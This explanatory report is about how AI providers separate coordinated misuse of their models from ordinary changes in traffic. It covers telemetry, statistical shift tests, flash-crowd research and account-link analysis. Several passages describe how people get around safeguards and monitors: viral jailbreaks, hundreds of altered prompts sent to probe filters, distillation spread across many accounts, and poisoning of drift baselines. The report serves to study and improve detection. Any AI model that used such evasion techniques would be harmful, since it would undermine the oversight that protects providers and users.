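# Telling coordinated misuse of AI systems apart from ordinary changes in use

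## What does a provider see, and what has to be told apart?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. Some customers type into a chat app, and others use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. A company that offers a model like this is a *provider*, and its records of how people use the model are its *usage telemetry*. Telemetry covers the content of conversations and *metadata*, which is everything about a request other than its text, such as the time, network address, payment method and account age.

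Providers need telemetry for billing and for planning how much computing power to buy. They also search it for people who misuse the models in an organised way to run scams, spread propaganda, break into computers or copy the model itself. These people often divide their work among many accounts so that no single account stands out. Ordinary use also produces sudden surges, repeated prompts and groups of similar accounts, which causes most of the difficulty in telling it apart from organised misuse.

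### One request, step by step

Suppose a small firm sells software that uses a provider's model to draft replies to customer complaints. The firm has opened an account as an *organisation*, entered payment details and received an *API key*, a secret string that its software attaches to every request so the provider knows whom to bill.

Someone who signs up for a chat app gives the provider more personal information. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists a name, an email address and a phone number, plus payment information if the person buys a subscription. The app also automatically sends the device type, operating system, browser, internet provider, time zone setting, times of access and IP address (a number that identifies a network connection and reveals its rough location). For the small firm, the IP address is normally its own server's, so the provider does not learn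 where the clerk who pressed the button was.

The request names a model and carries the prompt. Around this point the provider runs safety classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text is to break the rules. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has classifiers assign severity levels to both prompts and outputs. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model into risk thresholds, and it can hold back the response to a user who may be violating its policies while it runs further checks. If a check fails, the response never starts. Otherwise the model answers, and the provider records the answer. An answer can include more than text. PPC Land reported that Anthropic's revised policy covers outputs that send messages, modify files or deal with outside services on the user's behalf.

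Providers keep these records for different lengths of time. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs on its API customers for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Account information, billing and usage statistics are a separate category, "system data", which contains no customer content. Some customers obtain *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not store their prompts and responses after answering, though it still keeps system data. In its consumer products, Anthropic keeps chats that its automated systems flag as violations for up to two years, and the classification scores for up to seven (*How long do you store my data?*). An investigator looking back four years may therefore find a high score but no text to check it against.

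### Who stands behind an account

These records are about accounts, while an investigator wants to know about people. A consumer account usually corresponds to one person, although some families share a login and some people have both a work account and a private one.

Thousands of people may use an AI system through one customer's API key. To the provider, a tutoring app with 10,000 pupils is one organisation whose servers send prompts all day, and one pupil's misuse looks like the organisation's. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that customers attach a *safety identifier*, a stable code for each end user, to every request. The customer makes the code by hashing a username or email address, which means running it through a function that always gives the same output for the same input and is hard to reverse. Vercel, whose gateway forwards requests to several providers,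 offers the same mechanism for Anthropic and Meta. But the identifier is optional, and the provider depends on the customer to assign it honestly.

A *proxy service* resells access to a model through accounts it controls, often to people the provider does not serve. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who take payment in yuan and forward each customer's request to Claude or ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these services from legitimate middlemen. They count a service as a "shadow API" only if it gives access in restricted regions, sells that access using its own credentials and does not publicly document where it sends requests. This definition excludes Microsoft's Azure, routers such as OpenRouter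 that disclose their routes, and gateways that forward a customer's own key.

Many customers of proxy services are ordinary users. Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals, and they do not treat the use of such a service as misconduct in itself. Other customers use proxy services to hide what they are doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed unrelated customers' requests with *distillation* traffic, meaning requests whose answers serve to train another model. Distillation is a standard method, but providers call it illicit when someone does it covertly and without permission. The provider then faces many accounts that one business controls and many people use, with no fixed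 match between person and account.

### Shifts and campaigns

A *distribution shift* is any change over time in the statistical make-up of traffic, whatever its cause. If requests in Portuguese rise from 3% to 5% of the total over a month, that is a distribution shift, but a provider cannot tell from the percentages alone why it happened.

Shifts in use arise in two ways. Suppose that programmers account for 60% of conversations and ask for code 90% of the time, while students account for the other 40% and ask for code 10% of the time. Coding then makes up 58% of all conversations. If students return in September and their share rises to 60%, coding falls to 42%. This is a *mix change*: the shares of the user groups change while each group behaves as before. If instead the shares stay the same but the students start a programming course and ask for code 35% of the time, coding rises to 68%.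 This is a *behaviour change*, because existing users have started to do something different.

A *campaign* is sustained use, by one operator or a cooperating group, that breaks the provider's rules and hides its purpose or origin. It usually involves several accounts. The *operator* is the person or organisation that controls the accounts. A gang that spends three months writing romance-scam messages from forty accounts in invented names is running a campaign. So is a proxy service that conceals its resale business from a provider that forbids it, even if all its customers only want help with homework.

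A campaign can produce either kind of shift. If scammers open forty new accounts, they add a group to the traffic, which appears as a mix change. If they take over forty existing accounts instead, the same activity appears as a behaviour change. If the provider has many millions of users, forty accounts may not change any total enough for anyone to notice. Identifying the type of shift therefore narrows down what happened but doesn't show whether anyone did wrong.

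### Three separate questions

An analyst who reports "suspicious activity" may mean any of three things: that traffic changed, that one operator or cooperating group is behind the activity, or that the activity breaks the rules. Each needs its own evidence, because none of them implies another. The invented examples below cover all eight combinations. The jailbreak in the third row is a prompt that gets a model to drop its safeguards.

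| Did traffic change? | One operator or group? | Against the rules? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A scam ring opens 4,000 accounts in a week |
| Yes | Yes | No | A company gives 5,000 employees access on the same Monday |
| Yes | No | Yes | A jailbreak goes viral and thousands of strangers try it |
| Yes | No | No | The school year begins |
| No | Yes | Yes | A propagandist runs the same six accounts at a steady rate for a year |
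| No | Yes | No | A retailer's software rewrites product descriptions every night |
| No | No | Yes | About as many unrelated people as yesterday ask for forbidden explicit text |
| No | No | No | An ordinary Tuesday |

A company rollout can be hard for a detector to tell apart from coordinated misuse. The accounts are all new, they may share a payment method and a network, and on the first morning the staff may all paste in the same template from a training slide. Anthropic cited identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing as signs of coordination in one of the distillation campaigns of 2026, and an honest rollout can show all three. Accounts can also be coordinated without being under common control, as in a class assignment. If two hundred students paste the same essay question on the same evening from the same campus, they are coordinated because a teacher set the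 task, but each student controls only their own account.

In the opposite case, a viral jailbreak, thousands of accounts send nearly the same forbidden prompt within days without anyone directing them. An analyst who took the similar text as proof of a single operator would search for one in vain. The provider can respond by fixing the weakness in the model, but this helps much less against a determined operator, who will soon try something else.

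Whether accounts are coordinated can decide whether a provider bans them. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system Anthropic uses to group conversations of similar meaning and summarise each group. Among the groups, they found many accounts using the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Strangers copying a popular prompt from a forum could have produced the same pattern. The company generally does not ban an account for a single violation of this kind, and Tamkin and colleagues state that it banned these accounts for the coordination, not the content.

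Some campaigns don't involve a group of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected members of an extortion group stole AI API keys during their break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. Searching for links between accounts is of little use in such a case, because the misuse ran on a single stolen credential. A campaign that doesn't change the totals, like the propagandist's in the table, may be discovered only through outside information. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company gets leads from intelligence partners and open sources as well as its own detection tools.

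### Why checking one conversation at a time is not enough

The simplest safeguard scores each conversation separately and acts on those above some threshold. This works when the harm is visible in the text, but fails when an operator's prompts are the same as honest people's, because any threshold low enough to catch the operator also catches the honest people. The provider then has to tell them apart by how often the prompts come, how many accounts send them and for what purpose.

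Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. One such prompt could come from any business student, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow capability, the more likely explanation is that someone is collecting training data. Tamkin and colleagues report a similar case, in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. The coordinated abuse violated Anthropic's usage policy, but no individual conversation did, so even a perfect classifier of single conversations would have passed them all.

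Attacks on safeguards can also be spread over many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers trying hundreds of slightly altered versions of one prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. In it, Anthropic also argues that espionage and extortion campaigns show up only across many requests. For that reason, it required 30-day storage of conversations with its most capable models from June 2026, even for customers with zero data retention, but dropped the requirement within three months, as CX Today reported. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the safety systems it had been running for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction alone.

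Tamkin and colleagues point out that their system finds patterns across conversations only where there are many similar ones, so it is no use for finding a single instance of extreme misuse. A provider therefore needs to check individual conversations as well.

### What the mistakes cost

Classifiers that judge text already make errors in both directions. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged requests for help with résumés, questions about network programming, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The same classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group the researchers titled as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Detection across accounts can also cast suspicion on an innocent account because of what other accounts in its group do. Tamkin and colleagues noted this risk, and as of 2024 Anthropic did not act automatically on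 such groupings alone.

A false alarm about an API customer can affect everyone who uses that customer's key. If an organisation repeatedly hits high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. For certain models with strong hacking skills, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation that sends no safety identifiers. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. However, OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier that it has blocked under its GPT-5 checks.

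A missed campaign continues to do damage. In the three weeks that the attackers used the stolen API key, they broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. The key had been stolen from a company. Leaving it active let the attackers keep using it, but revoking it without warning could have cut off any legitimate software that depended on it.

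## How does ordinary use change, and can a statistical test explain a change?

An analyst who sees a sudden rise in requests on one subject has to judge it against the large ordinary changes in an AI system's traffic. TechSpot reported that ChatGPT's users sent around 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and over 2.6 billion a day a year later.

### Growth and changing tasks

Traffic can grow because more people visit or because each person visits more often. The World Bank found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew 113% in a year, with 42% more users and 50% more visits per user (1.42 × 1.50 = 2.13). So both many new accounts and a general rise in activity per account were normal that year.

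Individual accounts also change as they age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a sample of accounts opened since October 2025. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample excludes banned users, so these increases are the average pattern among accounts that OpenAI had found no reason to remove.

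New users differ from earlier ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) reports that early adopters were disproportionately male, that this gap has narrowed dramatically, and that growth is faster in lower-income countries. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that the newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier.

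Tasks change too. In the year to July 2025, writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages to 24%, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Chatterji and colleagues compared groups of users by sign-up date and found that this rise was mainly a behaviour change, with existing users turning to ChatGPT more for private purposes, rather than a mix change caused by casual newcomers.

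### The calendar

School terms strongly affect use. In the United States, ChatGPT users send more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year and more than 180 million a week in summer, according to OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026). Messages also increase on Sunday evenings. The effect depends on how a course uses AI. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) compares five sets of student chatbot messages, and in four of them the messages cluster at the end of the semester. In the fifth, where teachers had built AI into the weekly coursework, students used it throughout the term.

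According to hourly data in the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They were about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. An analyst who saw this rise and fall without the label "tax" might well suspect automated activity that someone had started and then stopped.

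People often guess the cause of a shift from the total alone. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens (fragments of words) it handles. Its OpenAI traffic peaked at 97.4 billion tokens on 27 May 2025 (Futurism), then averaged 36.7 billion a day in June and reached 78.3 billion on 18 September (TechRadar). Both outlets attributed the changes to students. That may be right, but OpenRouter's customers are developers, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts their number at more than five million. A few large customers switching to a cheaper model in June could have caused the same drop.

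This argument had already come up in 2023, when ChatGPT had its first summer dip. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Fortune (2023) that only fully mature apps show seasonal dips, because fast growth hides them in younger ones. By that reasoning, the dip meant the boom was ending, but the nearly sixfold growth between June 2024 and June 2025 suggests it was not.

### Product launches

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator inside ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, said that over 130 million people made more than 700 million images with it in the first week. Many of them asked for a photograph redrawn in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, so unrelated people sent very similar prompts within days of each other. Chatterji and colleagues found that multimedia requests jumped in April and then partly fell back. Their share of messages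 was about 2% in July 2024 and just over 7% in July 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that after the company released a successor to the image generator in April 2026, the share rose to 7.8% worldwide and to more than one message in ten in Brazil and Colombia.

Use also shifts when new models arrive. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent to one hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. DeepSeek's models dominated at first, then lost share to newer ones. The median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to below one hundred, and users who joined later typically sent longer prompts than those who joined earlier. One popular model had little activity until many users became active within the same few days and sent requests at similar times. Nixon and colleagues suggest that these may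 have been related accounts or coordinated applications, for instance someone spreading traffic over several accounts to stay under platform limits. They could not check this explanation because their records contain no prompts.

### Requests that no person typed

An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. At each step, the agent's software writes another request and sends it to the model. *TraceLab* (2026) is a collection of records from coding agents. In these records, prompts accumulate and grow long, tools trigger frequent requests, and activity pauses when the agent waits for a person.

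Agents now account for a great deal of AI use. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of when such requests arrive. It covers two weeks of traffic, 11.7 million requests, on a platform for general-purpose agents. Automation started 35.8% of the tasks, with no person involved at that moment. Tasks that people started followed the working day, while automated tasks were spread more evenly over 24 hours. Many automated jobs repeated, and 88.3% of these recurring tasks belonged to jobs that typically ran again within half an hour.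 On a platform like this, it is not unusual for an account to send nearly the same request every few minutes all night.

Heavy use did not indicate automation either. The busiest 5% of sessions produced 56.1% of all requests, and most of those requests came from sessions in which a person had started every task.

Permitted and prohibited use can look alike. In July 2025, Anthropic said that some of Claude Code's biggest fans were running it "continuously in the background, 24/7" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it called these uses remarkable and wanted to enable them. In the same round of announcements, it complained that customers were sharing accounts and reselling access, VentureBeat reported. A subscription in constant use could fit either description. Business use can look equally suspicious. In Anthropic's March 2026 data, the share of API traffic that automates sales, including drafting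 cold emails, had at least doubled in three months.

### Flash crowds and attacks in 2002

Website owners faced a similar problem a generation ago. A *flash crowd* is a surge of real visitors, for example after a news event. In a *denial-of-service attack*, someone tries to stop legitimate users from using a service, often by flooding it with requests. In *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002) looked for features that distinguish the two.

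They had server logs of two flash crowds, one from a website where viewers played along with a television show and the other from a site that published the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. The Chilean log covered 32 and a half hours, but 88% of its requests fell within 282 minutes. For attacks, they used two logs of password-guessing attempts and five logs of Code Red, a computer worm that spread in July 2001 and sent each server a malformed request.

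The researchers sorted the visitors' IP addresses into network groups, using the tables by which internet routers decide where to send data. Addresses in one group usually belong to the same company, university or internet provider. Four differences stood out:

- **Earlier visits.** Of the network groups that sent requests during the flash crowds, 42.7% (television) and 82.9% (Chile) had visited the site before. In the Code Red logs the overlap was between 0% and 14.3%.
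- **Spread over networks.** Real visitors came in large numbers from a few big networks. The busiest 10% of groups sent 60% of the requests to the television site and 90% of those to the Chilean one. The worm's requests came from infected machines scattered widely, and in three of the logs at least 72% of the groups contained a single attacking machine.
- **Speed of each visitor.** People slowed down when the overloaded site slowed down. The worm kept to a fixed rate whatever the server did, and single machines guessing passwords sent 600 to 1,000 requests a minute.
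- **What they asked for.** Real visitors requested a few pages very often and many others now and then. Nearly all the attacking requests went to between one and three files.

Comparing earlier visits only works for groups, because few individual visitors had been to the site before, even in the innocent surges. In the slides they presented with the paper, Jung and colleagues describe a procedure based on the finding. The server records which networks visit in quiet times. When it is close to overload, it drops requests from networks it has no record of and from visitors whose request rate is far from the average. Jung and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that this is unfair to people on small networks, who are less likely to have a neighbour who visited earlier.

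Of these methods, the comparison with earlier visits applies best to AI systems. A provider can check whether a wave of new accounts comes from networks, companies and countries where it already had customers. The same unfairness applies too, because ChatGPT use is growing fastest in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa, where a provider has less history to compare with. Real AI users should also be spread unevenly over networks, because people are spread unevenly among internet providers. Speed is a weaker sign now that legitimate software sends so many of the requests, much of it on a timer. Narrow demand means little in the weeks after a launch, as the Ghibli portraits showed.

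The evidence was also thin. Support for the feature that best separated flash crowds from attacks came from two flash crowds and four worm logs that each held fewer than 200 attacking requests. Wendell and Freedman later studied thousands of flash crowds in *Going Viral* and remarked that until then there had been little beyond anecdotes about single servers. The Code Red worm also did not disguise its requests as those of ordinary visitors.

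### One rise, three explanations

The website owner's question was about a flood that nobody could miss. For a provider the change is often a small movement in one topic's share. Suppose there are only two groups of users. Students send 80% of the traffic and ask about computer security 1% of the time. Engineers send 20% and ask about it 10% of the time. The share of security questions in the total is

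p = Σ w_g p_g = 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.028, or 2.8%,

where w_g is group g's share of the traffic and p_g is how often that group asks about the topic. A month later the share has risen to 4.6%. At least three things could have happened:

- Engineers have grown to 40% of the traffic, and everyone behaves as before: 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.046.
- The groups are the same size, but engineers now ask about security 19% of the time: 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.046.
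- Neither group has changed, but a campaign has added requests that are all about security and make up about 1.85% of the new total: 0.9815 × 0.028 + 0.0185 × 1 = 0.046.

The total does not determine which of these is true. With two groups there are three unknowns (one group's share of the traffic and each group's rate), and the total gives only one equation. Each additional group adds more unknowns.

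If the provider can measure each group separately, it can divide the change into two parts. The mix part is the sum, over the groups, of each group's change in size multiplied by its average rate over the two dates. The behaviour part is the sum of each group's change in rate multiplied by its average size. In the first explanation, the mix part is −0.20 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.018, which is the whole rise, and the behaviour part is zero. In the second, the mix part is zero and the behaviour part is 0.018.

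Anthropic did this kind of breakdown in June 2026, comparing two products instead of two dates. People left more decisions to the model in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat products, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks.

The result depends on how the analyst defines the groups, so a correct calculation can hide a campaign even if its operators did not plan for this. Suppose the provider groups accounts by their prompts and puts the campaign's accounts among the engineers. Engineers then make up 21.5% of the traffic and appear to ask about security 17.8% of the time. The calculation attributes about 1.6 of the 1.8 percentage points to changed behaviour, and the analyst reports that engineers have become more interested in security. If the analyst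 instead groups accounts by age, and the campaign's accounts are all new, the same requests appear as a mix change. The old accounts behave as before, and a new group has arrived that asks only about security, which points towards the campaign.

Total traffic helps a little in telling the possible causes apart. If the engineers' share doubled because more engineers came while the students stayed, traffic would be up by a third. If it doubled because students left for the summer, traffic would have halved. The campaign adds less than 2%, which is hard to see when use already varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends.

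### Shift tests

Statisticians commonly use three general methods to decide whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The example shows the result each would give.

The *population stability index* comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether this year's applicants resemble the ones they built their model on. The analyst sorts the data into bins, takes each bin's new share minus its old share, multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share over the old share, and adds up the results. By convention, a value under 0.1 means little change and a value over 0.25 means a large change. For the rise from 2.8% to 4.6%, with one bin for security and one for everything else, the index is 0.009. Security's share has grown by almost two thirds, but the index is far below 0.1 because the topic is a small part of the traffic.

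With the two user groups as bins, the harmless growth in engineers scores 0.196. The campaign scores 0.0013 when its accounts are counted as engineers, so the harmless change scores nearly 150 times as high as the harmful one.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) sets out *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure that needs no bins. The analyst first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, and chooses a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity between pairs of old prompts, plus the average between pairs of new prompts, minus twice the average between an old and a new one. If the within-set averages are 0.30 and 0.34 and the average across the sets is 0.31, the result is 0.02. To see whether that could be chance, the analyst pools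 the old and new prompts, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the result, repeating this many times. If hardly any random split gives a value as high as 0.02, the analyst concludes that the two sets differ.

The third method trains a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. The analyst labels each prompt by its date, trains the classifier on half of the prompts and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it will be right about 50% of the time. In the example, a classifier that could recognise engineers' prompts would be right 60% of the time after the innocent growth. A classifier that recognised every one of the campaign's prompts would be right only 50.9% of the time, because there are so few of them. With 10,000 test prompts, chance moves the score by about half a percentage point either way, so 50.9% would be borderline evidence of a change, but with 100,000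 it would be clear evidence.

Even that assumes every prompt is an independent draw. In real traffic, one account may send thousands of related prompts, so chance variation is larger than the formula gives.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), an early and influential study, compared methods like these. It changed collections of images in known ways, such as by adding noise or removing part of one category, and checked which tests detected the changes. The best approach was to run the images through an already trained classifier and compare its outputs on old and new data. Classifiers that distinguished old data from new were more useful for picking out the images most typical of a change.

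The tests also detected a difference in data that nobody had altered, between the training images and the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Many of the images that showed the difference most clearly were sixes, which leaned slightly more to the right in one set than in the other. The difference was real but harmless. If a provider handles millions of requests a day, a sensitive test will nearly always detect a difference between this week's traffic and last week's, because the traffic really does change.

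Later work has tried to make the alarms more useful. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) looks only for shifts likely to make a deployed model's predictions worse. "Harmful" here means harmful to accuracy, so a clearly worded scam request would not count. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) has a language model read samples from two sets of text and propose a sentence that is true more often of one than of the other. For a provider, "more of the new prompts ask about breaking into routers" is much more useful than a test result of 0.02, but it doesn't show whether the prompts come from students on a new course or from one gang.

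### Breakdowns that could separate the causes

The analyst has to look at accounts, not just the total, to explain a change in use. The table breaks the example down in four ways.

| Breakdown | More engineers arrive | Engineers change their habits | A campaign starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account age | The extra questions come from new accounts | They come from established accounts | They come from new accounts, or from old ones that change abruptly |
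| Concentration | Many accounts each ask a few | Most engineers ask somewhat more | A limited set of accounts asks about little else |
| Persistence | The rise lasts while the engineers stay | It fades with a news story or lasts with a new habit | It lasts until the operator stops or the provider intervenes |
| Links between accounts | Some accounts share an employer or a network | No more links than before | Accounts may share payment details, infrastructure or prompts |

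The clearest difference between the campaign and either innocent change is how concentrated the security questions are in particular accounts. After either innocent change, the typical engineer still asks mostly about other things. The campaign adds a set of accounts used only for security questions. A chart of accounts by their share of security questions would show these as a separate lump at the far end, even though the total is the same. A company that sells a security scanner will also appear there. The analyst needs a baseline for concentration too, because Nixon and colleagues found that most models, including many heavily used ones, got the majority of their requests from relatively few users.

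Account age is informative because new accounts tend to be used for certain kinds of tasks. In Anthropic's data, the tasks with the newest users were simple ones, such as writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party. A wave of day-old accounts all asking about router firmware would depart from that pattern.

Persistence takes longer to assess, and an ordinary rise can be either brief or lasting. Tax questions vanished within a day of the deadline, which most people would accept as proof of an ordinary cause. Image requests stayed high after March 2025, and that rise was ordinary too. Persistence can rule out a passing event as the cause once the rise has outlasted the event. Links between accounts, such as shared prompt templates and coincidences in time, bear most directly on whether there is a single operator, but each kind of link can mislead in its own way.

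None of the four is conclusive alone, but one can correct a false impression given by another. A company rollout looks suspicious when judged by account age and links, but its prompts usually spread over many subjects within weeks as staff find their own uses.

### When an adversary causes the drift

So far, this section has treated changes in use as independent of the provider's detector, as changes caused by school holidays are. A campaign's traffic may depend on the detector, because the operator loses accounts when it works and so has a reason to change whatever exposed them. Researchers call the resulting change *adversarial drift*.

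The features identified in the 2002 flash-crowd study described attackers who had not yet had to adapt to them. Three years later, *Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005) reported that professional attackers with tens of thousands of hijacked machines were increasingly imitating the browsing of a large crowd. Saravanan, Shanmuganathan and Palanichamy (2013) later argued that traffic-flow characteristics could not, on their own, expose attacks that hide inside a flash crowd.

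However, a signal that an operator can defeat by imitating ordinary use may still be worth keeping if the imitation is expensive. In the security example, the campaign sends about 18,900 requests for every million ordinary ones. To reduce the share of their requests that concern security to an engineer's level, the campaign's accounts would have to send ten times as many requests, and someone would have to pay for them.

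An adversary can also manipulate the baseline, because many detectors relearn what is normal from recent traffic. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) examined this weakness in *ANTIDOTE*, a study of systems that watch for abnormal flows in large computer networks. If an attacker adds a little extra traffic in each period, the detector gradually learns to treat it as normal, and a later attack no longer stands out. A version the researchers built on statistics less affected by extreme values was considerably harder to mislead. Korycki and Krawczyk (2022) address the same problem for systems that learn continuously, in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. They are concerned that ordinary drift detectors adapt to any coherent change, including one that an attacker has planted.

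*Approaches to Adversarial Drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) recommends using a separate classifier for each kind of unwanted activity, with human analysts continually correcting them, instead of a single classifier that divides everything into good and bad. When one family of attacks changes, the analysts can see which classifier has started to fail and repair it without disturbing the others. The paper also recommends that such systems explain what they have found as well as flag it.

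If a provider avoided the creeping baseline by comparing today's traffic with a fixed sample from a year ago, it would detect a year of ordinary changes along with any slow changes by an adversary. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the leading models, the length of the answers and the habits of new users all changed within twelve months. The provider would therefore get an alarm every day and would have to explain each one by examining the accounts behind it.

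## When do links between accounts point to one operator?

An investigator who finds forty accounts that ask about little except router firmware still has to work out whether one operator runs them. The investigator would naturally start by looking for details the accounts share, such as a payment card or a network address. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how many unrelated people share the same details.

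### From shared details to clusters

Fraud investigators often draw accounts as a *graph*, in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share a detail. Every kind of shared detail has an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one.

| Shared detail | Why one operator's accounts share it | Why unrelated accounts share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment card | The operator has only so many cards | A family or firm pays for several people |
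| Network address | The accounts run through the same few machines | A campus, office or mobile network puts many people behind one address |
| Device | One computer logs into many accounts | Relatives share a laptop |
| Email pattern | A program made up the names | An employer gives all its staff addresses of the same form |
| Creation burst | A script opened the accounts in one go | A product launch or the start of term |

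Patterns in account names can be quite crude. Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues (2015) studied accounts that share network addresses in *EvilCohort* and inspected 100 clusters by hand. In one cluster, every account name consisted of two dictionary words and a four-digit number. In another, every name was a string of 20 random letters and digits. Creation dates are useful in combination with network addresses. *Multiple Accounts Detection on Facebook* (2018) mentions a method, developed on LinkedIn data, that uses both to find fake accounts registered by the same person.

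The simplest way to find clusters in the graph is to start from one account, follow its links to other accounts, and repeat from each of those until no new accounts turn up. According to @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), LinkedIn first groups accounts that share characteristics, then classifies each group as benign or malicious. The second step is necessary because the accounts of a family or a company also form a cluster.

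### How much a shared detail is worth

The weight of a link is a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = (chance that two accounts of one operator share the detail) / (chance that two strangers share it)

A ratio of 1 means the detail is no evidence either way. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 20,000 of them use the same university network address. If the owner of one of those 20,000 accounts secretly runs a second account, there might be an 80% chance that it uses the university address too. For a stranger's account, the chance is 20,000 in 10 million, or 0.2%. The ratio is therefore 0.8 / 0.002 = 400.

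Suppose a payment token, the code that stands for a card number in the provider's records, appears on three accounts. An operator might reuse a card half the time. The chance that another account picked at random has the token is 2 in 10 million, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.0000002, or 2.5 million.

The campus address links 20,000 accounts, which form about 200 million pairs. Nearly all of these are pairs of different students, although even 400 sounds like strong evidence. The token links only three pairs, which an investigator can check in an afternoon.

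The provider can count the ratio's denominator in its own records, but it has to estimate the numerator using only the past campaigns it caught.

The ratio also depends on which unrelated accounts are used for comparison. Suppose an operator opens 60% of its accounts in a single week, and 1% of all the provider's accounts date from that week. A shared creation week then has a ratio of 60. But if the two accounts are also on the same campus and the week is the first of term, the right comparison is with other accounts on that campus. If 30% of those date from the same week, the ratio falls to 2. An analyst who multiplied 400 by 60 would be treating the start of term as evidence that one operator runs both accounts.

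### Fifty trillion pairs

A provider that compares every account with every other will find many coincidental links, even if each coincidence is rare. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. If only one in a million pairs of unrelated accounts shares some detail, that still produces about 50 million innocent links. A campaign of forty accounts contains 780 pairs. Even if all of them are linked, innocent links outnumber them by about 64,000 to one.

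Following links from one account to the next makes this worse, because it chains strangers together into one cluster. Suppose Ana shares a home connection with her flatmate Ben, Ben shares an office network with Carla, and Carla's firm pays for her account and Dev's with the same card. Ana and Dev have never met and share no direct link, but they are in the same cluster. If Dev runs a scam, Ana's account is three links from a scammer's.

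With 50 million innocent links among 10 million accounts, each account has ten on average. In a random graph, a single huge cluster forms once the average passes one link per account, and at ten links it includes nearly every account. To avoid this, the chance that any two unrelated accounts are linked by coincidence has to be below one in ten million. At one in twenty million, an account's cluster contains two accounts on average, counting the account itself. Real coincidences are concentrated in households and offices rather than spread at random, so these figures are only a rough guide to when a huge cluster forms.

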